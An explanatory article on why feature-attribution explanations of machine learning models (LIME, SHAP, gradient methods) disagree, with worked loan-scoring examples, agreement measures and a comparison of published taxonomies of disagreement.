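# Disagreement among explanations of machine learning models

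## What it means for two explanations to disagree

A machine learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, debt, age and years in the current job, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. Many accurate models are too large for anyone to trace a prediction from input to output by hand. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such models anyway. The people affected by a prediction often want to know why the model made it, as do the managers and auditors accountable for it.

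An explanation of a model's prediction is usually a list of features, each with a number showing how much it contributed. Analysts can nearly always produce several such lists for one prediction, and the lists may conflict. For example, one may rank income first and another debt. Conflicts also arise when two equally accurate models rely on different features, or when a list doesn't match what a loan officer expected. Whether two lists conflict depends on what one compares, and people who work with explanations have compared them in quite different ways.

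### Attributions, rankings and kinds of explanation

The number beside a feature is its attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attributions for a prediction as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. A positive attribution means the feature raised the prediction, and a negative one means the feature lowered it. Sorting the features by the size of their attributions gives a ranking. Size normally means absolute value, so a feature at −0.30 ranks above one at +0.10.

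Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that explanations include counterfactuals (what would have to change for the outcome to change), comparisons with similar cases, and rules, as well as attributions. Most research on disagreement concerns attributions, which are easy to compare because they all assign numbers to the same features.

Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu, where the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Analysts can build one from local explanations, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's attributions over many predictions,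 and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists this as an advantage of local methods. But *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall and hardly at all to a particular prediction. A global ranking with income first is therefore compatible with a local ranking with debt first, and a fair comparison is between explanations of the same scope.

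The other distinction concerns where the explanation comes from. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Small decision trees and linear models with a few weights are interpretable in this sense. A linear model with hundreds of active features arguably is not, since nobody can take in that many weights at once. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For more complex models, analysts use a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Each method has its own settings and assumptions, so switching methods can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

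### Six explanation methods

Much of the evidence on disagreement concerns six post hoc methods. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, only need to run the model on altered inputs, so they work with any model. The other four use gradients (derivatives of the model's output), so they only work with models that have them, such as neural networks.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user sets.

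Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a base value, the average prediction when nothing about the case is known.

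The plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Because it measures this at only one point, it can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

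Gradient times Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In a linear model this gives weight times value, which is the term the feature adds to the sum. A feature with a value of zero always gets an attribution of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) observes that the method can therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background if the image format codes black as 0.

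Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To remove these fluctuations, they proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. They saw little further change when they used more than about 50 copies.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

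IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For the function that goes flat at x = 1, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1, even though the plain gradient at x = 2 is 0.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

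For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed.

The interviewees described what they meant by disagreement. For 21 of them (84%), two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, typically the first five to ten, because this set was "the most critical piece of information". Nineteen (76%) paid attention to the sign of a feature's contribution. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. Eighteen (72%)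 cared about the order of the top features, and 16 (64%) about the relative order of particular features they had in mind, such as whether salary ranked above credit score.

Twenty-four of the 25 (96%) thought that attributions from different methods were not directly comparable, and they were right. Suppose a feature in a linear model has a weight of 2, a value of 3 and an average value of 1. The plain gradient is 2, Gradient times Input gives 6, and SHAP gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 if the features are independent. These numbers measure different things about the same term, so 2 and 6 do not conflict, just as a speed and a distance do not. Ranking the features removes the difference in units, but the methods still measure different things, which is one reason their rankings can also conflict.

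The sample was small, with 25 people from two industries in one country, and all of them already used several explanation tools. That 84% of them had encountered disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how common it is among data scientists in general, and we can't tell from that figure how many predictions the disagreements affected. The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners mean by disagreement, which is what Krishna and colleagues used them for.

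### Six measures of agreement

From the interviews Krishna and colleagues derived six measures, which they went on to apply to six methods and four datasets. The measures are easiest to follow on a small case. Suppose that two methods explain the same loan decision, with these results:

| Feature | Attribution in A | Rank in A | Attribution in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | 1 | +0.20 | 2 |
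| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Age | +0.10 | 3 | −0.05 | 4 |
| Tenure | +0.05 | 4 | +0.15 | 3 |

Four of the measures compare only the top k features of each explanation, where the analyst chooses k. Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its attribution has the same sign in both explanations, and rank agreement counts it only if it holds the same position in both rankings. Signed rank agreement requires both the same position and the same sign. All four range from 0 to 1, and signed rank agreement is never higher than the other three because it is the strictest.

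With k = 2, both lists contain income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/2 = 1. Income is positive and debt is negative in both, so sign agreement is also 1. But income ranks first in A and debt ranks first in B. Neither feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

The other two measures apply to a set of features that the user selects, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Here every feature moves by one place, so Σd² = 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that have the same order in both rankings. Of the six pairs here, two change order (income and debt, age and tenure) and four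 keep it, so the agreement is 4/6, or about 0.67.

A and B agree perfectly, moderately or not at all, depending on what is compared. A loan officer who wants to know which factors counted for and against the applicant can treat the two explanations as equivalent, because in both, income helped and debt hurt. But an applicant who wants to know the single most important factor gets a different one from each.

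### How the verdict depends on the measurement

The same measure can give very different results depending on which features are compared. Krishna and colleagues designed rank correlation and pairwise agreement for features of interest to the user, but *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) restates rank correlation as a measure over all features. A and B have a rank correlation of −1 and a pairwise agreement of 0 for a user who cares only about income and debt, but both measures are 1 for a user who cares only about income and age.

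The correlation also depends on whether the ranking takes account of minus signs. If an analyst ranks the features by their signed attributions, from most positive to most negative, income comes first and debt last in both explanations. Only age and tenure swap places, and the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Neither convention is wrong. Smilkov and colleagues faced the same choice when drawing heat maps. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, while for white handwritten digits on black the positive gradients carried the useful signal.

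Other researchers use different measures. *MCIR* (2026) compares complete rankings by (1 − τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that change order, so for A and B it is 1/3, or 1 minus their pairwise agreement. For the top features, it uses the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of three share two features, feature agreement is 2/3, but the Jaccard similarity is 2/4 because the lists contain four different features in total. Figures from two papers may therefore differ because of the formulas used, even when the explanations agree to the same extent.

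Measures of rank and measures of size can differ sharply on whether two explanations disagree. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each prediction of a fixed model. The software fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a sample of background data, here 100 rows, so a new sample can change the attributions. On a credit dataset of 45,000 cases, the Euclidean distance between two runs exceeded the reference level for random variation in roughly 0% of comparisons. The Jaccard distance between the top three features exceeded its own reference level in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and on how the sample was drawn. When several attributions are nearly equal, a small change in their size can reorder them.

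However, part of that contrast comes from the two reference levels. The one for Euclidean distance assumes that the attributions in every explanation total 0.4 in size, so explanations with small attributions can hardly exceed it. The Jaccard level is so low that replacing a single feature in the top three is enough to exceed it. The experiment establishes the narrower point that attributions can stay close in size while the list that a person reads changes. In the paper's most striking case, the model rated a loan applicant a bad risk with probability 0.94. One run put credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in the top three, while another put savings, checking account status and credit history there. That applicant is an outlier. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

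The table below shows how the top-k measures for A and B change with the choice of k, the length of the list. The last two columns give the feature agreement expected from two unrelated rankings of four features and the lowest possible feature agreement.

| k | Features in both lists | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Rank agreement | Expected by chance | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
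| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | income, debt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | income, debt | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | all four | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst would find complete disagreement at k = 1 but complete agreement on features at k = 2. At k = 3, feature agreement is 0.67, which is the lowest possible value because two lists of three drawn from the same four features must share at least two.

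The problem is worse for text, where the features are words or pieces of words and their number varies from sentence to sentence. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list earlier studies that set k at 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11, mostly without testing the effect of that choice. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, applied six attribution methods, and found that agreement between most pairs of methods rose with k. They also tried lists of variable length, keeping each word whose attribution exceeds both its neighbours' and the sentence average. These lists averaged 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. They raised the agreement score of Gradient times Input by 0.10 compared with a fixed list of one word and by 0.02 compared with a list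 of four, but brought no gain over lists longer than five. Cutting every list at the same short length therefore explains some of the apparent disagreement, but far from all of it.

How much two explanations disagree also depends on what counts as one feature. In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) show a sentence pair for which no two methods pick the same four words. But most of the methods pick some word from the phrase "are standing" and some word from "are unloading", so they agree more when compared phrase by phrase than word by word.

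Whether longer lists of top features agree more depends on how agreement is measured. Hwang and colleagues counted how often the set of top features changed at all between two runs. For a neural network on a German credit dataset with 16 features, the set changed 14.3% of the time for the top two features and 45.7% for the top five, averaged over four ways of sampling the background data. A longer list has more places for at least one difference, even while the share of features in common goes up. Two explanations can therefore count as different by this measure when most of their top features are the same.

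The agreement expected by chance between two unrelated explanations depends on the measure. For the top k features in two unrelated rankings of n features, expected feature agreement is k/n and expected rank agreement is 1/n, regardless of k. Expected pairwise agreement is ½, and expected rank correlation is 0. Because these chance levels are far apart, raw scores can differ between measures for that reason alone. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk scores. Feature agreement there cannot fall below 0.6, and its chance level is about 0.71, compared with 0.14 for rank agreement. They report that feature and pairwise agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, as one would expect from the chance levels alone, whatever the explanation methods were doing.

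How strongly a correlation indicates agreement also depends on the number of features. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, counts disagreement as substantial when Spearman's coefficient is below 0.5, and prefers ranks to raw attributions because practitioners and regulators work with ranks. By that standard A and B, at 0.6, do not disagree substantially. But four features have only 24 possible orders, and five of those correlate with any given ranking at 0.6 or better, so two unrelated explanations would reach 0.6 about one time in five. With twenty features, they would do so less than one time in a hundred. A fixed cut-off is convenient but is a much weaker test for a model with few features than for one with many.

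Unrelated rankings may be too weak a baseline for comparing two explanations of the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter one, the Mallows model, which generates noisy copies of a single underlying order. Each pair of features that a copy puts in the wrong order multiplies its relative probability by a fixed factor. They set the factor near 0.4 to roughly match the variation they had observed, so the baseline depends partly on the data it is used to assess. It still tests whether two explanations differ by more than noise, rather than whether they have anything in common. With four features and a factor of 0.4, two noisy copies of the same order differ on about two of the six pairs on average, the same number as A and B, whereas unrelated orders differ on an average of three.

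## The four kinds of explanation disagreement

Measuring how far two rankings differ does not show why they differ. A lender with two conflicting explanations of a loan refusal may have two models that rely on different features, two methods that measure different things about one model, or staff who expect different answers. *EXAGREE* (Li, Deng and Barnard, 2024) sorts such conflicts into stakeholder, model, method and ground-truth disagreement. Researchers had already studied all four, but mostly one at a time. Krishna and colleagues, for example, compared methods on the same model. The paper also presents an algorithm of the same name that searches among accurate models for one whose explanation suits a given stakeholder.

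### One loan decision, four kinds of conflict

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear model and measures each feature in standard deviations from the average applicant. A second linear model gives more weight to tenure and less to income but predicts repayment about equally well, which is possible if income and tenure rise together among past borrowers. One applicant scores well below average under both models, and the lender refuses the loan.

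| Feature | Applicant's value | Model 1: weight | Model 1: SHAP | Model 2: weight | Model 2: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.40 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Debt | +2 | −0.5 | −1.00 | −0.3 | −0.60 |
| Tenure | −1 | +0.3 | −0.30 | +0.7 | −0.70 |
| Age | +1 | +0.1 | +0.10 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| Ranking | | income, debt, tenure, age | debt, income, tenure, age | tenure, income, debt, age | tenure, debt, income, age |

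As in the earlier linear example, the plain gradient gives the weights, and the common version of SHAP multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the average.

Here, r(M, φ) is the ranking that method φ gives for model M, and r(k) is the ranking that stakeholder k expects. The ranking one can read directly off an interpretable model M is t(M), which Li and colleagues call the ground truth. S is the set of stakeholders and Φ the set of methods. R is the Rashomon set, which contains every model M with L(M) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(M*), where L is the error on the data and M* is a well-trained reference model. In most of the paper's experiments ε is 0.05, so a model qualifies if its error is at most 5% above the reference model's. ∃ means "there is at least one".

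Stakeholder disagreement exists when at least two stakeholders expect different rankings:

∃ k, l ∈ S, k ≠ l: r(k) ≠ r(l)

The loan officer might expect the ranking income, tenure, debt, age, while the risk manager expects debt, income, tenure, age. They would disagree even if the lender had never built a model, because the condition for this kind of disagreement doesn't involve a model or an explanation method.

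Model disagreement exists when one method gives different rankings for two models in the Rashomon set:

∃ M, M′ ∈ R, M ≠ M′, φ ∈ Φ: r(M, φ) ≠ r(M′, φ)

SHAP puts debt first for model 1 and tenure first for model 2, although the lender could have deployed either.

For method disagreement the model stays the same and the method changes:

∃ M ∈ R, φ, φ′ ∈ Φ, φ ≠ φ′: r(M, φ) ≠ r(M, φ′)

On model 1, the plain gradient ranks income first because the score is most sensitive to income, while SHAP ranks debt first because this applicant's debt is far from average and moves the score most.

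Ground-truth disagreement has two conditions, both limited to the interpretable models in the Rashomon set, R_I:

∃ M ∈ R_I, φ ∈ Φ: r(M, φ) ≠ t(M)

∃ k ∈ S, M ∈ R_I: r(k) ≠ t(M)

A post hoc explanation or a stakeholder's expectation can conflict with what the model's own structure shows. If the lender ranks model 1's features by their weights, SHAP's ranking differs from that one in the order of income and debt, and the loan officer's differs in the order of debt and tenure.

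### Compound disagreement

Several kinds often occur together, which Li and colleagues call compound disagreement. They write the case of two models and two methods as a chain:

r(M, φ) ≠ r(M, φ′) ≠ r(M′, φ) ≠ r(M′, φ′)

All four rankings in the loan table differ. If one analyst explains model 1 with the plain gradient and another explains model 2 with SHAP, the first gets income as the top feature and the second gets tenure. They can't tell from those two lists whether the model or the method caused the difference. To find out, they would have to change one at a time. Even then, the effect of changing the method depends on the model. Switching from the gradient to SHAP changes the top feature for model 1 but not for model 2.

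The same thing happens with real models. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 neural networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news articles. Within a dataset, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. For each network that was accurate enough, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five explanation methods by how much the two methods' top features overlapped. If agreement depended only on the methods, this ranking would be the same for every network. But Kendall's coefficient between the rankings for two networks averaged only 0.63 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. These averages are probably too high, because Müller and colleagues left out coefficients that were not statistically significant, which with ten pairs means everything between about −0.5 and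 0.5.

The stability of an explanation can also depend on the combination of model and method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, studied three networks that classify chest X-rays. They measured the overlap between the image regions an explanation highlighted before and after a second phase of training, using only images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With the LayerCAM method, the overlap was 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, it was 0.64 and 0.69, so the order of the two networks reversed. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods.

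Whether these networks belong in one Rashomon set depends on how error is measured. All three score above 0.99 on AUC, which measures how well a model separates the classes. But DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of the test images, while the other two misclassified 2.7%, so a tolerance of 5% on the error rate would exclude DenseNet201.

### Unequal, but by how much?

Each of the four conditions requires only that some pair of rankings differ. With 20 features, swapping the two least important is enough, even though Spearman's coefficient between the rankings stays above 0.998. The conditions also become easier to satisfy as the sets grow. A large Rashomon set almost certainly contains two models with different rankings under some method, so a lender who learns only that model disagreement exists has learned very little. The experiments in *EXAGREE* include a random ranking as a control, and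 if Φ contains that control, method disagreement exists for practically any model.

Li and colleagues use a graded measure, Spearman's coefficient, when they search for a model that suits a stakeholder. They also prove that different rankings can have the same correlation with a target. If the target order is A, B, C, D, E, then A, C, B, E, D and B, A, C, E, D both correlate with it at 0.8, but only the first ranking keeps A at the top, so the two are not equally good for someone who reads just the top of the list.

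Hwang and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking and so can distinguish a swap there from a swap at the bottom. It takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these shares with weights that favour the shorter lists. For four features, with the weights Hwang and colleagues specify, swapping the top two lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.75, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.95. Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 in both cases.

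They also offer a definition that could replace "some pair differs". For repeated runs of one explanation procedure, they count explanations as multiple if

Pr[δ(a, a′) > τ] ≥ α

where a and a′ are two explanations drawn at random, δ is a measure of disagreement, τ is a threshold and α is the share of pairs that must exceed it. The same form would work for the four kinds. With δ as 1 minus rank-biased overlap, τ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the lender would report model disagreement only if at least one in ten pairs of models differed by more than 0.2. A swap of income and debt at the top would count towards that, and a swap of tenure and age at the bottom would not. The price is that the lender has to choose all three quantities and also decide how to draw the pairs. For models, the result depends on how one samples the Rashomon set.

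### Where the kinds overlap

In the loan case, the plain gradient of model 1 is the same list as the model's weights, so a conflict between that list and SHAP is both method disagreement and ground-truth disagreement. Calling it ground-truth disagreement also implies that one ranking is correct and the other is a failure of the method. If the weights conflict with the loan officer's expectation, replacing SHAP won't help, because the officer disagrees with the model itself. The lender has to find out whether the officer or the model is wrong. It is odd to put this problem in the same category as a failure of the explanation method.

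If the Rashomon set contains an interpretable model, stakeholder disagreement also implies ground-truth disagreement. When two stakeholders expect different rankings, that model's ranking can match at most one of them.

The experiments in *EXAGREE* show how much the kinds of disagreement overlap. Li and colleagues used the coefficients of a logistic regression, a model that is linear before it converts its score to a probability, both as the ground truth and as a stand-in for what stakeholders want. On a dataset of adult incomes, SHAP's ranking for that model had a correlation of 0.48 with the coefficients, while the plain gradient's was 1.00. SHAP's lower correlation illustrates a conflict between methods, a conflict with the ground truth and a dissatisfied stakeholder. To illustrate stakeholder disagreement, *EXAGREE* suggests thinking of the methods themselves as stakeholders, a thought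 experiment that provides no evidence about what real people expect.

The ground-truth conditions also assume that everyone agrees on what t(M) is. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates three levels at which people may disagree about faithfulness: what the concept means, how to specify it precisely, and which indicator best measures a given specification. It places the disputes it examines mainly at the second level, because an explanation's form does not determine what the explanation claims. For model 1, "income ranks first" is correct if it means that the score is most sensitive to income, and "debt ranks first" is correct if it means that debt moved this applicant's score furthest from the average. Taking the ground truth from the weights means treating both rankings as claims about sensitivity.

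### Cases with no place in the scheme

The notation r(M, φ) assumes that a method gives a single ranking for each model. But SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad all use random sampling, so a second run can change the ranking. None of the four conditions covers this. One could repair the scheme by adding the random seed s to the notation and a fifth condition:

∃ M ∈ R, φ ∈ Φ, s ≠ s′: r(M, φ, s) ≠ r(M, φ, s′)

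A change of settings is harder to classify. Sarpong and Commey describe a method as a bundle of choices, including the baseline and how to represent a missing feature. They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. On that view, SHAP with a different baseline is a different method, so a conflict between explanations that use different baselines is method disagreement. Increasing the number of samples makes the estimate more precise without changing what SHAP estimates, so a conflict that disappears with more samples belongs with disagreements between repeated runs.

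A more surprising omission is the conflict between a stakeholder's expectation and a post hoc explanation, r(k) ≠ r(M, φ), as when a loan officer finds a SHAP chart for a neural network implausible. The stakeholder condition covers only conflicts between people, and the ground-truth condition covers only conflicts between people and interpretable models. Yet the EXAGREE algorithm tries to reconcile exactly these two rankings, r(k) and r(M, φ).

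The model condition limits a model's error over the whole dataset but not its prediction for the person whose case is being explained, so one model may approve an applicant whom an equally accurate model refuses. The two explanations should then differ, because they explain opposite outcomes. Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two models only on cases where both predict the same class, and Thackshanaramana also holds the predictions constant.

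### The later version

In a later version of the paper, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EXAGREE*, kept stakeholder disagreement and merged model and method disagreement into "technical" disagreement. Ground-truth disagreement survives only in the appendix, as a name for interpretable models whose explanations are not what stakeholders expected. Three scores do most of its work. Each is a Spearman correlation between two rankings:

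- Faithfulness compares the explanation that a stakeholder receives with the model's own workings.
- Plausibility compares that explanation with the stakeholder's expectation.
- Stakeholder-Machine Agreement compares the expectation with the model's workings.

If the loan officer receives the SHAP explanation of model 1, and the weights count as the model's workings, faithfulness is 0.8, plausibility is 0.4 and Stakeholder-Machine Agreement is 0.8. For the risk manager, who expected exactly SHAP's ranking, plausibility is 1 and the other two scores are still 0.8. These scores are a clear improvement because they are graded, they separate the two halves of ground-truth disagreement, and plausibility covers the missing conflict between a stakeholder and a post hoc explanation.

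Merging models and methods was less successful. The condition for technical disagreement is the same chain of inequalities that the first version used for compound disagreement. Taken literally, each ≠ applies only to its two neighbours, and nothing requires M and M′ to be different models. If two methods disagree about a model M, setting M′ = M satisfies the whole chain. If no two methods disagree about any model, the first inequality fails. The condition is therefore equivalent to method disagreement alone. Perhaps it was meant to require that all four rankings differ from each other, but that is too strict, because it excludes two models that differ from each other while both methods agree about each of them.

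A simpler condition covers both sources:

∃ M, M′ ∈ R, φ, φ′ ∈ Φ: r(M, φ) ≠ r(M′, φ′)

If this holds, there must be model disagreement, method disagreement or both, since otherwise every method would give every model the same ranking. Even with a better formula, though, the lender can't tell from the merged category whether the cause is the model or the method. The merger matters less for the paper's purpose, because its algorithm keeps one method and searches among models.

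The definition of faithfulness also fails to separate errors in an explanation from differences between models. It compares an explanation of model M with the workings of the reference model M*. When M and M* differ, a low score may mean that the two models rely on different features, even if the explanation describes M perfectly.

### Two other classifications

Müller and colleagues compare explanations of the same case and classify each comparison by whether the model or the explanation method changes. They call it numerical stability if neither changes, solution diversity if only the model changes, and the disagreement problem if only the method changes. They leave out the combination where both change. Their scheme does not include stakeholders or ground truth, but it does include repeated runs, and their results show why repeated runs need to be included. On a dataset of dry beans, they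 increased the number of SmoothGrad samples until the next increase no longer halved the variation between runs. Fifty samples were enough for 39 of the 99 networks, but 12 needed 125, the largest number tried, even though the networks differed only in their starting weights.

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ways an explanation can fail the person who receives it. Some failures come from the system. An explanation is misleading if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Explanations are contradictory if parts of one explanation conflict ("competing"), if one method gives inconsistent explanations for similar or identical cases ("unstable"), or if different methods or settings conflict ("incompatible"). Other failures arise with the user, who may have wanted a different type of explanation, find that it contradicts what they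 know ("counterintuitive"), or misread it because of a cognitive bias.

| What conflicts | Four kinds (2024, first version) | Comparison scenarios (2023) | Explanation failures (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one method on one model | no place | numerical stability | unstable |
| Two methods on one model | method disagreement | disagreement problem | incompatible |
| One method on two models | model disagreement | solution diversity | no category of its own |
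| Two methods on two models | compound disagreement | left out | no category of its own |
| Post hoc explanation and interpretable model | ground-truth disagreement | no place | misleading, if the explanation is unfaithful |
| Post hoc explanation and stakeholder | no place | no place | counterintuitive |
| Two stakeholders | stakeholder disagreement | no place | no place |

The only category that all three classifications share is conflict between two methods applied to one model. Distinguishing a change of method from a change of model is nearly as common. Thackshanaramana calls these orthogonal questions, and Hwang and colleagues separate them in the same way, by listing what varies and what stays fixed. Bove and colleagues, however, mention equally good models only as one source of instability. Like Li and colleagues, they distinguish conflicts inside the system from conflicts with people.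 Müller and colleagues had no reason to make this distinction because they studied no users.

The typology of failures is also harder to apply than the other two. Bove and colleagues call explanations incompatible only if each is faithful to an accurate model. An analyst with two conflicting explanations of a neural network usually can't tell whether both are faithful, so can't tell whether they are incompatible or one of them is misleading. The analyst can establish method disagreement just by comparing the two lists.

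## Why explanation methods disagree about the same model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, income x₁ and savings x₂, with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5 × x₂

Income adds to the score only up to a ceiling of 1, so an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The standard explanation methods rank these two features differently, even though the function is fully known and deterministic.

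The gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0.5), so savings rank first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (1, 0.5), so income ranks first. Income gets credit for the full point it adds, as x did in the earlier example of a function that goes flat. Shapley values with the same baseline are also (1, 0.5), because raising income from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the score regardless of savings. But with a baseline of (1.5, 0), both methods give (0, 0.5) and savings rank first again, because an income of 1.5 is already above the ceiling.

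All of these answers are correct. The gradient shows that slightly more savings would raise the applicant's score, but slightly more income would not. The baseline of (0, 0) compares the applicant with a person who has no income and no savings. The applicant scores 1.5 points more, and income accounts for 1 of those points. The baseline of (1.5, 0) compares the applicant with a person who earns 1.5 and has no savings. The applicant scores 0.5 points more, and savings account for all of the difference.

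With LIME, widening the neighbourhood can change which feature ranks first. Suppose LIME draws many altered copies of the applicant, taking both features from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It gives each copy the weight exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the copy's distance from the applicant and w is the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficient for income equals the weighted share of copies whose income is below the ceiling. Nearly all the weight falls on copies above the ceiling in a narrow neighbourhood, but most of it falls on copies below the ceiling in a wide one, and income overtakes savings at w = 1.

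| Method and settings | Income | Savings | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | savings |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | income |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME, width 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME, width 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | tie |
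| LIME, width 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | income |

How LIME generates its copies matters as much as the width. If it adds normal noise to the applicant's values, fewer than half of the copies ever fall below the ceiling, so income can't rank first at any width. If it switches features off by setting them to 0, it gives (1, 0.5) at every width.

### Baselines, absent features, paths and outputs

To compute Shapley values, one needs a number v(S) for every set of features S, the output when only the features in S are known. A model can't run on half an applicant, so the analyst has to decide what to put in place of the missing features. The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions with certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that this holds only once v is fixed, and that researchers have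 defined v in several ways:

- Baseline: replace each missing feature with its value in one chosen reference input.
- Random baseline: do the same with many reference inputs drawn from the data, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: average the output over the cases in the data that share the known feature values.

The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In one example, a model returns y² and ignores a second feature, x. In almost all the data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The prediction for that case is 25, which is 22.5 above the average of about 2.5. Since x is 5 only when y is 5, either value is enough to determine the prediction, so the conditional version divides the 22.5 equally between the two features and gives x 11.25. Both baseline versions give x nothing.

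The same thing happened with real data when Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it is supposed to ignore. The conditional attributions correctly describe what each feature reveals in the data, but the auditor would want to know what the model does.

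The baseline versions mix the applicant's values with reference values, which may produce a combination that never occurs, such as a high income with no tax payments. The model's output for such a combination may be meaningless because no training data constrained it. Sarpong and Commey describe an ongoing dispute in which some researchers prefer the baseline approach because it doesn't confuse correlation with the model's use of a feature, while others prefer the conditional approach because it stays close to realistic cases. The two approaches give the same results when the features are independent.

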